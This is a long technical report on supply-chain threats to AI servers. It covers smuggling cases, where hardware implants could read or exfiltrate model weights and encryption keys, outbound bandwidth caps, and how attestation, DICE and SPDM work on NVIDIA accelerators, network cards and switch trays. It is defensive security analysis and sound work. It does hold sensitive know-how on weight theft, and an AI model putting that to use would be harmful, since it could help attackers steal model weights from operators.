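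The same news report covers a case that did end in a conviction, that of Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu. He and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling charges after buying Nvidia accelerators and sending them abroad with false shipping papers. One shipment went to Singapore as "Computer Servers" and then on to Hong Kong. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China. The case is good evidence that shipping papers can misstate a box's contents and destination, but the reports of Hsu's plea do not mention any alteration of the chips.

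### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

In a larger case, American prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert complete servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identified it as Supermicro (Super Micro Computer), which one defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

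According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. A shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that did not work.

The manufacturer audited one warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say that before a later inspection by the Department of Commerce, the broker Ting-Wei Sun and another man unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Justice Department's account leaves out whether the inspectors were deceived and where the stickers came from, although according to some press reports they came off the real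 servers.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* still attributed the details of the dummies to the indictment, so it is unclear how much of the warehouse story he admitted. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive.

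### What the smuggling cases show about custody

In these cases, the people who opened the boxes were working with whoever had ordered the hardware to deceive manufacturers, customs officers and inspectors. The cases are not examples of interdiction, because no honest buyer received a machine that a stranger had secretly opened. Nobody has alleged that the smugglers added an implant.

They do show how much access an intermediary can have. The engineers in New Jersey had time to test accelerator boards outside their boxes, in a warehouse whose operator had often not been told what the pallets contained. Someone who wanted to alter the boards would have had much the same opportunity, and a warehouse worker would have struggled to tell testing from tampering. A data centre that buys through resellers has reason to ask for the name of every firm that has stored its equipment, as well as the seller's.

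It is unclear whether a buyer would have noticed. The tape in New Jersey partly worked, because the agents could see that someone had covered it. But the smugglers only needed to get past officials who might never open the box. An intelligence service trying to deceive the buyer would presumably take more care with the packaging, as the NSA's staff did with network equipment.

Labels proved less reliable than seals in these cases. Anyone can print a copy of a serial number sticker, or loosen the original with a hair dryer, and put it on a different machine. Receiving staff who compare stickers with an order can catch accidental delivery errors, but they learn little about whether someone has swapped or altered the hardware. A better check is to compare the order with an identity that the machine can prove electronically. Some makers supply signed component lists for this purpose.

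Anyone who switched on a dummy server would have seen at once that it didn't work. An altered server is harder to detect because it still works, and it may carry its own genuine label.

### How much the absence of a case proves

Guo and Tomlinson illustrate model theft with cases of distillation that the AI company Anthropic flagged. In distillation, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. This copies the model's behaviour without obtaining its weights or needing access to the hardware, which may be one reason an attacker would not bother with an implant, at least when an imitation is good enough.

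Official inquiries into the smuggling networks were still going on in late 2026. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it had been investigating Super Micro, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The possible offences are false declarations about server purchases and related crimes, so investigators will not necessarily examine circuit boards.

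The older cases also suggest that a few years without a public discovery should not be very reassuring. The typewriter implants went unnoticed for about eight years, and only a leak exposed the Syrian operation. Models whose weights a state might want to steal have been running at large companies for only a few years. An implant installed in 2024 could easily still be undiscovered, or known only to a victim who has kept quiet. The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence against frequent and careless tampering, which would probably have been discovered by now, but very little evidence against a few careful operations.

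## Where could an implant read model weights, and how could they get out?

There is no public case of an implant reading model weights, so any estimate of where one could do so has to start from how AI servers move data. To steal weights, an implant has to be somewhere they pass in readable form, and what it reads has to reach someone outside the building. Many places in a cluster meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet.

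The table shows the path of an example model's weights from storage to the accelerators and on to other servers. The model has a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each, so it occupies one terabyte, which its operator splits evenly over the eight accelerators of one server. Several entries depend on confidential computing, a mode that operators have to switch on. In this mode, the processor and the accelerator encrypt data or block access to it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

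| Segment | Readable in normal operation? | How much of the model passes | How hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage system | Often not, because of disk encryption | All of it, many times over | Moderate: disks slide out of the case |
| Storage network and the server's network card | Depends on the operator | All of it | Fairly easy: standard cables and slots |
| Host memory | Yes, unless confidential computing is on | All of it, during loading | Moderate: sockets inside the case |
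| PCIe | Yes, unless confidential computing is on | 125 gigabytes per accelerator, during loading | Moderate: connectors inside the case |
| HBM | Yes, even with confidential computing | 125 gigabytes per accelerator, continuously | Very hard once the package is sealed |
| NVLink | Yes on older NVIDIA hardware; on newer hardware, unless confidential computing is on | Little in use, up to all of it in training | Hard: wiring within the boards |
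| Cluster network | Depends on the operator | From a small slice to all of it | Easiest: cables and switches outside the server |

### From storage to the accelerator

Companies often encrypt data in storage and on the network but not in memory, according to an industry definition reproduced in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A thief who steals a disk from a well-run storage system would therefore get an encrypted file. The disk may hold many versions of the model, because operators save checkpoints during training. Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that let a run resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model" and finds that existing security standards do not protect checkpoints well enough.

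When a server loads the model, the file arrives through its network cards. If the server's processor decrypts the file, the cards handle only encrypted data. A card handles readable weights if the operator leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed, or if the card decrypts the file itself, as some can.

The weights then usually pass through the server's main memory. Without confidential computing, any software that controls the machine can read them there, and so can a device on the memory's wiring. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that with confidential computing, the processor encrypts whatever it writes to the protected part of memory.

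The weights travel from main memory to the accelerators over PCIe. Engineers have long used PCIe analysers to test new chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how an analyser sits between the server and a device, quietly records everything that crosses the connector, and makes the recording readable. These analysers are common, and a hidden tap would work in much the same way. With confidential computing on, NVIDIA's accelerators encrypt the data they send and receive over PCIe, so the tap would record only ciphertext.

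A tap on one accelerator's PCIe connection would pick up only that accelerator's share of the weights, 125 gigabytes in the example. To get a working model, the thief would need to tap all eight connections, or get the missing shares by tapping accelerators in other servers that run the same model. The model may also be split into fewer shares. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists a server whose eight accelerators have 288 gigabytes of HBM each, so the example model would fit on four of them, with little room to spare.

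The weights cross PCIe when the server loads the model, which takes seconds or minutes. After that, the link mostly carries users' requests and the model's answers, so a tap that wasn't recording during the load can't capture the weights until the next restart. In a large data centre that may be soon, since hardware failures repeatedly force operators to reload models and checkpoints.

### Why HBM is hard to tap, and how software can read it anyway

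The accelerator has to hold the weights in readable form to compute with them. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its HBM, even in confidential mode, and relies on blocking access instead. NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the package and probes the connections inside, because its designers consider this "highly impractical".

Good physical reasons support that judgement. Cables unplug, PCIe cards come out of their slots, and switches are separate boxes, so someone can insert a device at any of these points and reconnect everything. Thousands of microscopic connections join HBM to the accelerator chip inside a sealed package. An attacker would have to open the package, reach many of those connections without disturbing very fast signals, and reseal it so that the accelerator still worked under heavy load and cooling.

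All this applies to an attacker who gets hold of a finished accelerator. The firm that joins the chip to its memory handles both before sealing them together, and the memory maker handles the memory before that. An attacker with help inside either company could in principle tamper with the parts at that stage.

An attacker doesn't need to open the package if the server can read the accelerator's memory. Gu and colleagues note that in normal mode, server administrators can freely read and change the accelerator's memory and control registers over PCIe. Altered firmware that takes over the server would have the same access. The difficulty of probing HBM therefore protects the weights only if something also stops the server from reading them.

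Confidential computing is meant to do that. Gu and colleagues tested one part of the barrier by reading the whole block of control registers on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 registers, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether they leak anything useful. The experiment did not test the protected memory that would hold the weights, so it does not show that the weights were exposed.

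Data can also remain in an accelerator's memory after a job ends. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system does not clear the memory properly, the next user may find remnants of the previous user's data.

### Between accelerators and between servers

When a model is answering requests, its weights stay in HBM and the accelerators mostly exchange intermediate results. A tap on NVLink would then copy data derived from users' requests, which may be sensitive, but not the weights.

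During training, by contrast, accelerators must repeatedly share the corrections each has calculated for the weights. Guo and Tomlinson list parameter updates and checkpoints among the data that cross the cluster. A thief with an early copy of the weights and a full record of the later updates could reconstruct the final model. Some training methods keep each part of the model on one accelerator, which sends it to the others whenever they need it, so the entire model can cross the links in a single training step.

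NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators, which include the H100 and H200, do not encrypt NVLink traffic. The newer Blackwell accelerators can encrypt it in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker could intercept Hopper traffic either on the links or at the NVSwitches, the chips that route data among the accelerators. In their test server, every accelerator connected to all four NVSwitches, so if traffic spread evenly, one altered switch would handle about a quarter of it.

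The volume of traffic would make it hard for any implant to capture the weights. Supermicro gives the NVLink speed of its Blackwell server as 1.8 terabytes per second, or about 6,500 terabytes an hour at full load. NVIDIA gives 3.6 terabytes per second for the next generation. No small device could store all that, so an implant would have to recognise the weights and discard everything else. Defenders have a similar problem. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that methods for monitoring ordinary business networks may be infeasible at this volume, and that the links between accelerators have no points at which to inspect traffic.

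The network between servers is the easiest part to reach, because its cables and switches are outside the server cases and technicians replace them routinely. Many of the cables are optical fibres, with a thumb-sized module at each end that converts between electrical signals and light. How much of the model passes through a module depends on where the module is in the network. If 100 servers each write an equal part of a one-terabyte checkpoint, each server's link carries 10 gigabytes, while a switch close to the storage system may handle the whole checkpoint.

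Some operators also train one model across several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which joins its sites with dedicated fibre, and warn that attackers can target such connections. The cables run long distances outside guarded buildings, so encrypting the traffic on them matters more than encrypting traffic between two racks in the same room.

### What each class of tampering could reach

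*Altered firmware* is most useful to an attacker in a device that controls other devices. A BMC does not normally handle weights, but Nertney and Mandakolathur note that it can give a technician remote screen and keyboard access and can update the accelerators' firmware. An attacker who controls the BMC might therefore take over the server and read its memory. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's accelerators give the BMC only basic health information and disable their debugging connection.

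The accelerator's own firmware is a harder target, because NVIDIA's accelerators load only firmware that the company has signed. Altered firmware in a network card or switch could copy or misroute traffic. Many switches can already copy one port's traffic to another for troubleshooting, so the attacker might not need to add much. An optical module's firmware is a poor place to read data from, because it usually just manages the laser and reports the temperature.

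A *substituted component* can access whatever the genuine part would have handled. A replacement network card could collect all the weights that enter the server, provided they arrive unencrypted or the card decrypts them. A replacement optical module could collect any readable traffic on its fibre. Replacing a whole accelerator is much less plausible, because the substitute would have to match the performance of one of the most advanced chips in production. Keeping the genuine accelerator chip and replacing a simpler part on its board would be easier.

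An *added device that takes part in communication* does not have to wait for the weights to pass. Devices on PCIe commonly read the server's memory without involving the processor, so in normal mode a hidden device might be able to request data after loading has finished. Confidential computing blocks devices from accessing protected memory by default. A device on a BMC's management wiring could give commands or change settings, but the wiring is slow, so it would be a poor way to move a terabyte of data.

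A *passive tap* on an unencrypted link to storage might capture all the weights. On an accelerator board, it could copy PCIe or NVLink traffic, but the timing and volume problems described above would apply.

An *altered chip* is the most powerful implant and the hardest to arrange. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which sets requirements for RAND's highest security level, warns that someone who modifies an accelerator during manufacture can install back doors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". Encrypting the links does little to protect against an altered accelerator, because the accelerator has to decrypt the weights to use them. An altered switch chip is less powerful because it receives only the data that other devices send through it. Neither chip has its own connection out of the building, so the attacker would have to hide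 the stolen data in ordinary traffic or rely on a second implant.

### The arithmetic of extraction

A trillion weights at 8 bits each make 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing that number by a connection's speed in bits per second gives the time needed to send the model. The table also gives the time for one of the eight shares and for a 256-bit encryption key.

| Speed | Whole model (1 terabyte) | One share (125 gigabytes) | 256-bit key |
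|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 2.5 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | Under a millisecond |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | Under a millisecond |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 32 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 bit per second | 254,000 years | 32,000 years | About 4 minutes |

These are minimum times, since a real connection also carries other traffic and has to resend data that arrives with errors. Storing the weights at 16 bits would double the times, and 4 bits would halve them. A thief might accept a less precise copy to save time, but the implant would then need enough computing power to round the weights before sending them.

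#### Over the network

The data centre's own network is the fastest way out. A server's BMC typically has a 1 gigabit per second network port, which could transmit the whole model in an afternoon. But operators usually keep BMCs on a separate management network with no direct path to the internet, and a terabyte sent from there to an unfamiliar address should be noticeable. An implant in a network card or switch could send its data alongside a large volume of legitimate traffic. It could also send the data slowly, but would then risk detection for months. The NSA's implant in Syria also used the owner's network, but it only had to contact its operators and give them access.

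#### By radio

An implant with a radio transmitter can send data without using the owner's network, as IRONCHEF and the typewriter implants did. It needs power, an antenna and a nearby receiver, and its signal has to escape a metal case and be picked up over the building's electrical noise. At 1 megabit per second, sending the example model would take three months of continuous transmission, so unlike the typewriter implants, it could not hide by keeping its transmissions very short.

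Thiergart and colleagues propose closing this route with radio shielding, filtered power supplies and a ban on all wireless devices in the rooms that hold the weights. Ordinary data centres rarely take such strict measures. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, current standards seldom recommend adequate control of stray signals at unclassified sites.

#### By collecting the implant

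An implant could also store what it reads until someone collects it. Memory cards the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so the obstacle is recording speed rather than capacity. If one accelerator's share of the weights arrives at 400 gigabits per second, it passes in 2.5 seconds. A small memory that records 100 megabytes per second would catch 250 megabytes of it, or 0.2%, and would need 500 loadings to capture the whole share, even if it never recorded the same part twice. Slower loading would let the implant record more each time, as would larger and faster memory, which is harder to hide.

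Collecting the board may be easier than it sounds, because failed boards go back to repair depots and old equipment goes to recyclers. A state that could intercept the delivery might also be able to intercept the return. Network monitoring would not detect this. However, the attacker has to wait for the right board to leave, and the model on it might be out of date by then. Operators can close this route by destroying failed boards on site, but then they cannot have them repaired.

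### Limiting what can leave

Model weights are so large that an operator can slow their theft by limiting the rate of outgoing data. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can do this at their gateways. Thiergart and colleagues make it a central requirement. Their draft puts every system with direct access to the weights into an isolated "Weight Enclave" within a single building. The enclave is part of a network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the rate of outgoing data, and the cap is supposed to hold even if nobody notices an attempted theft.

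For the theft of the example model to take at least a year, the operator would have to set the cap at about 250 kilobits per second. At roughly four bytes per token of text, that would allow some 8,000 tokens per second of legitimate output. That might be enough for a company that uses the model for its own research, but not for a public service with millions of users. Extending the period to ten years cuts the limit to 800 tokens per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

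The method only works if the model is much larger than its useful output, as the draft acknowledges. A 10-gigabyte model could be sent out under the same cap in less than four days. The operator also has to account for every route out. If each of a hundred connections had its own cap of 250 kilobits per second, a thief who could use them all would get the terabyte out in under four days.

A cap on outbound traffic at the network boundary does not stop data from leaving by radio or on a board that is shipped out. The device that enforces the cap also comes through a supply chain, and an attacker who tampered with it could invalidate the calculation. The operator would therefore want to inspect it more carefully than almost any other device.

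Besides slowing the data down, isolation can stop an implant from receiving instructions or reporting back. Its operators would then have to decide in advance what it should look for and when, and they would get no confirmation that it had reached the right building.

### The case against bulk theft, and the shortcut through keys

A sceptic could fairly argue that stealing a whole model with an implant is impractical. A device small enough to escape notice has little room for memory and little power. An ordinary 400-gigabit-per-second optical module uses roughly ten watts, and an implant that had to parse and sort traffic at that speed might need more. It would also have to dissipate the heat and get a terabyte of weights out.

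In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read the unencrypted NVLink traffic on Hopper systems. The reply confirmed that this is possible but listed practical difficulties. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably scarce, and the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. The tap might also disturb the signal enough to slow the machine or corrupt data, which the machine's users might notice. The reply described the lack of encryption as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

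These difficulties would stop most attackers, but they are less of an obstacle for a state. An intelligence service could steal or build a decoder, and an attacker inside the board factory could alter the board before anyone had a finished one to compare it with. Signal disturbance is the most serious difficulty because it comes from physics, not a shortage of equipment. But it only affects devices attached to somebody else's wire. A switch, network card or optical module normally receives the signal and sends out a fresh one, so a copy made inside it need not disturb the signal. Altered firmware also avoids the problem because it attaches nothing to the wire.

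The sceptic is therefore probably right that a tiny tap on an accelerator board could not collect the whole model by itself. The argument is weaker for altered network equipment with an unmonitored connection to the outside, and weaker still if the attacker wants a key rather than the model.

A company that encrypts its stored weights must give the key to any server that runs the model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the usual order in confidential computing, in which the server receives secrets such as the model's decryption key only after proving its state by attestation. An implant sending one bit per second could send out a 256-bit key in about four minutes, and hardly any of the objections about size, power and heat apply at that speed. Even if a limit on outbound bandwidth made the weights take a year to send, the key would take only about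 a millisecond.

But the thief still has to find the key, and may not be able to get it by listening to a link. NVIDIA's driver and accelerator agree on the key for their PCIe traffic through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret without sending it. A passive tap could therefore record the whole exchange and still not have the key. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the system also destroys these keys when the protected session ends or the accelerator resets, so a stolen key would unlock only traffic the thief had recorded from that session.

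The key to the stored file is much more useful to an attacker, because it works for as long as a copy encrypted with it exists. The key has to be readable somewhere inside the machine that decrypts the file, so the implants best placed to read it are altered firmware, an altered chip or a device on the server's memory. Researchers have already attacked server memory with interposers. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to keep such keys in a dedicated component that the rest of the server cannot read. This would remove the easier places to hide an implant, but an altered chip would remain an option.

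A key is also useless without the encrypted file, which is as large as the model. If every encrypted copy stays inside the enclave, the thief still has to get a terabyte out, which would take the same year. In practice companies make backups, send models to other sites and retire old disks, and they may guard encrypted copies less carefully because they trust the encryption. Even the strict SL5 draft requires operators to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media, and a thief with the key could get the model by taking one of those drives. Someone who copied an encrypted backup last year can use a key that leaks today, and changing the key afterwards does not protect that copy.

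## How does attestation work on accelerators and network equipment?

Software often decides whether a server has passed attestation and may receive a model's key, so the result has to be right without anyone inspecting the machine. How much a pass proves depends on what the device signed and what the verifier, the party or program that checks the device's answer, compared it with.

### One attestation, step by step

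Gu and colleagues traced the exchange on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. It runs roughly as follows, although the software can fetch the certificates before the report.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the accelerator through NVIDIA's driver.
2. The accelerator returns a report with 64 records. Each contains a measurement, which is a hash of a piece of firmware or of some settings. The accelerator signs the records and the nonce with a private key that only it has.
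3. The verifier checks the certificates that link this key to NVIDIA.
4. The verifier asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of those certificates.
5. The verifier checks the signature and looks for its own nonce in the report.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the firmware and compares them with the measurements.

If every check succeeds, the user can switch the accelerator to its "ready" state and give it work.

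A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Hashing the same file always gives the same number, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The verifier therefore needs only the hash that the maker published, not a copy of the firmware.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The H100's chain has five certificates. The accelerator supplies one for the key that signed the report and one for its permanent identity key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacturing. The driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier discards this root certificate and uses its own copy, because an attacker who controlled the driver could create a fake root certificate and a chain that matches it.

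Intel runs a service that checks accelerators together with processors, and gives a sample result for two Blackwell accelerators (Intel, 2026). The certificates for the accelerators' reports are valid until the end of the year 9999, so NVIDIA has to revoke a compromised accelerator's certificate rather than wait for it to expire. The verifier puts a second nonce in its revocation request so that nobody can intercept the request and replay a reply from before the revocation.

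The verifier chooses the file of reference values using the version numbers in the accelerator's own report, so an accelerator with genuine but outdated firmware would be compared with outdated values and could pass. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the version numbers among the contents of an attestation result, so an operator can require a minimum version. NVIDIA could also revoke the certificate for an old reference file.

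For its network products, NVIDIA describes itself as both the "endorser" that vouches for a device's identity and the supplier of the reference values. It also fills both roles for its accelerators. Intel's service normally forwards the accelerator's report to NVIDIA for checking, and returns no result if NVIDIA's server is down. Customers can run the verifier locally instead, but it still gets the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. An operator that disconnects its cluster from the internet, as the SL5 draft proposes, would need a safe way to bring this information in.

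### Measured boot and the root of trust

Firmware can't be trusted to calculate its own hash, because altered firmware could return the hash of the original. Measured boot avoids this problem by having each piece of code hash the next before running it, starting with a small piece that runs first. By the time altered firmware runs, earlier code has recorded its hash.

Users have to trust the first code a device runs, because nothing measures it. That code and the device's secret key form the root of trust. *Looking Forward*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, distinguishes a root of trust for one device from one for a whole platform. A platform's root of trust checks the platform's firmware and may also collect measurements from other devices.

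The H100 uses secure boot as well as measured boot. Under secure boot, a device refuses to run firmware without a valid signature from its maker. This would stop most altered firmware, but an attacker could still install an old version that NVIDIA had signed before discovering a flaw in it. Gu and colleagues give this as a reason for having attestation as well.

Some H100 boards have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, that starts the chain of firmware checks. This chip and permanent code inside the accelerator both check the firmware of a small internal processor, which then checks the firmware of the next. Outsiders can't follow the whole chain, so users have to take parts of the design on trust. Gu and colleagues could not determine how the last processor gets its firmware, and found that NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differed on which processor writes the attestation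 report. This difference has no practical effect on the verifier.

### DICE, or how a changed byte changes the key

Many devices combine measured boot with a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), in which the device's keys depend on the firmware it runs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the first step. The device starts with a secret number of its own and the hash of the first code it will run, and calculates

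first secret = H(device secret ‖ H(first code))

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Makers may use a keyed hash, HMAC(device secret, H(first code)), which protects the device secret better. The device then blocks access to its secret until the next reset and erases any traces of it from memory. The first code receives only the new secret, from which it can't work back to the original.

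Later steps repeat the calculation. According to Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, each one uses the current secret in place of the device secret:

next secret = H(current secret ‖ H(next code))

A toy hash shows the effect. It starts at zero and, for each number in the input, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. In this example, the device secret is 421, the first code is the bytes 10, 20 and 30, and the second code is the bytes 5 and 6. An attacker changes the 20 to 21.

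| | Genuine firmware | One byte changed |
|---|---|---|
| First code | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 21, 30 |
| Hash of the first code | 290 | 321 |
| First secret, from 421 and the hash | 380 | 411 |
| Hash of the second code | 161 | 161 |
| Second secret | 974 | 938 |

The second secret changes even though the attacker didn't change the second code. The toy function is insecure because anyone could reverse it. Real hash functions produce much longer numbers, and a small change in the input scrambles the entire result. With the widely used SHA-256, for example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

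The device never sends these secrets out. It derives a key pair from each one, and earlier code signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of the code that will use the key pair. Altered firmware therefore gets a different key pair and a certificate with the wrong hash. It could send a copy of the old certificate, but it wouldn't have the matching private key.

DICE doesn't detect changes to its own engine, the code that performs the first calculation, because those changes don't affect the resulting secret, according to the Trusted Computing Group. The engine is permanent in some devices. In others the maker can update it, so customers depend on how well the maker protects its update process. The manufacturer or the owner may also have a copy of the device secret, depending on how the factory installs it. Anyone with that copy and the firmware could calculate the same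 keys as the device.

### SPDM, the protocol for asking

A verifier has to send its requests in a format that devices from different makers support. Most of the equipment discussed here uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry association DMTF. Engineers from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Intel, Broadcom and Cisco, among others, contributed to DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, but their products don't necessarily all support it. The specifications also became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

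In SPDM, a requester sends messages and a responder answers them. The two first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic methods. The requester can then fetch the responder's certificates, send it a random challenge to sign, and ask for its measurements. The two can also agree on keys for an encrypted session. The same messages work over many kinds of connection, including the slow management wiring inside a server.

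The SPDM standard leaves important choices open. Signatures on measurements are optional, so a verifier that doesn't request them receives measurements that anything with access to the connection could have forged. A measurement can be either a hash or the raw data. DMTF leaves security policy to others, so two verifiers can both use SPDM correctly and reach different decisions about whether the same server should start.

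SPDM supports both attestation and encrypted sessions, which are easy to confuse. NVIDIA's driver and accelerator use SPDM to agree on their PCIe keys. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* lists the commands its network devices accept, which cover certificates, challenges and measurements but not key exchange, although the version NVIDIA uses, 1.1, introduced key exchange, as DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) shows. A network card can therefore pass attestation while all the traffic it carries is unencrypted.

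### What NVIDIA's accelerators measure

NVIDIA's reference values for an accelerator come in two files, one for the "driver" and one for the "VBIOS", the accelerator's boot firmware, which is stored in flash memory. The name "driver" is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the accelerator still passed attestation after they modified the driver and loaded it.

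The reply explained that the driver includes additional firmware, which it loads onto the accelerator. The accelerator measures this firmware, the VBIOS and its fuses, which are one-time switches that fix settings at the factory. It does not measure the driver, which runs on the server's processor.

This omission matters because the driver helps create the keys for the PCIe traffic. An altered driver could leak them, so something else has to check it. In confidential computing, the server's processor measures the protected virtual machine in which the driver runs, and the owner can include the driver in that measurement. Intel therefore calls an accelerator on its own an incomplete trusted execution environment (TEE) and recommends attesting it together with the virtual machine.

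The result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether the accelerator's debugging functions are off, which is useful for checking new equipment. But altered firmware in the server's BMC, boot firmware or disks would not change the accelerator's report, so the operator has to get measurements from those parts too.

### Which certificates a network card makes for itself

ConnectX is NVIDIA's main line of network cards. BlueField cards also have processors that can run an operating system and take over some of the server's networking. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, L1 to L6, that combines a factory identity with the results of DICE.

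| Certificate | When and where NVIDIA's equipment or staff create it | Firmware hash it contains |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Supplied as part of the card's firmware image | None listed |
| L4 | Installed at the factory in write-protected memory | None listed |
| L5 | Made by the card at each start | Hardware configuration and the first firmware that can change |
| L6 | Made by the card at each start | The firmware that runs during normal operation |

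The card signs its measurements with the private key for L6. L5 and L6 exist only in temporary memory, so the card recreates them at every start, and they reflect the firmware it has just loaded. L4 stays the same and links them to the factory. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describe the same arrangement for those cards, so the newest generation keeps the scheme. Owners can also install their own certificates alongside NVIDIA's.

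Support for attestation is less consistent on the older ConnectX-7. A firmware update added the feature, but only for "secure" cards with production certificates installed, according to NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 firmware release notes. Other ConnectX-7 cards may not support it at all, so a buyer who wants attestation has to order the right version.

Even a card that responds to an attestation request may send measurements that the buyer can't interpret. The first table in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* includes hashes of the first two stages of boot code, both with published reference values. It also includes a hash of the chip's security settings, which are held in fuses and in straps (connections on the board that set options at start-up), but gives no reference value for it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the reference file lists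 only measurements that affect the device's security, so it is odd that the file omits one called "IC Security Parameters". An operator could still record this hash when a card arrives and look for later changes, or compare it with hashes from similar cards, but neither method would establish that the first value was correct.

The entries in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* include a version number, a hash of firmware and a hash of the configuration supplied by the server maker, all with reference values. The configuration is worth measuring because an attacker might be able to alter a card's behaviour through its settings without changing its code.

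### A switch gives several answers

Network equipment often contains a whole computer as well as the chips that forward data. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the GB200 system's switch tray, the drawer that connects a rack's accelerators over NVLink. The tray's parts attest separately.

| Part | What it does | What the measurement covers |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Lets administrators control the tray remotely | The BMC's firmware |
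| FPGA | A chip whose circuits engineers configure by loading a file | That file |
| Control processor | Runs the switch's operating system | Its boot firmware |
| NVSwitch chips, two per tray | Route data among accelerators | Their firmware |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | A security chip that stores the control processor's measurements | The operating system's bootloaders and some boot settings |

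The BMC, FPGA, control processor and NVSwitches each rely on an external root of trust, which stores the signing key and measures the part's firmware. Each part has two flash memories for firmware, and the root of trust measures both, so the measurements should also reveal an altered copy in the spare memory. The root of trust also measures its own firmware.

A verifier has to collect all of these responses. Each tray returns six, five from the external roots of trust and one from the TPM, so a rack with nine such trays would return 54. An operator who checks only the NVSwitches can miss altered BMC firmware, even though the BMC can control much of the tray. The TPM's measurements stop at the bootloaders and don't directly cover the operating system, so the operating system's integrity depends on what the bootloaders check.

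The verifier can't query most of these parts directly. The BMC collects their signed responses and passes them to anyone who logs in with the right password. An altered BMC could withhold an NVSwitch's response but couldn't forge one, because it doesn't have the switch's key. It could also save old responses and resend them. If the verifier uses the switch's own software interface without supplying a nonce, the BMC generates one, so the verifier can't tell whether the response is new. The verifier therefore has to supply its own nonce and check that the response contains it.

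### Parts that cannot answer

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, says that "not every component is expected to be capable of attestation". It adds that a component that can attest may not cover everything it interacts with.

Some parts, such as circuit boards, connectors, plain copper cables, capacitors and fans, can't sign anything because they contain no processor or key. Others, such as memory modules, voltage regulators and many optical modules, contain chips and sometimes firmware but usually have no root of trust that a buyer can query. Whether disks and the small chips that boost PCIe signals have one depends on the model. NVIDIA's list of parts for its switch tray includes no cables, optical modules or power supplies.

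A genuine part with no root of trust can't answer an attestation request, so a missing answer from one isn't suspicious. An attacker who wants to add or replace hardware therefore has a good reason to choose such a part, since a substitute has to do the original's job but doesn't need a key.

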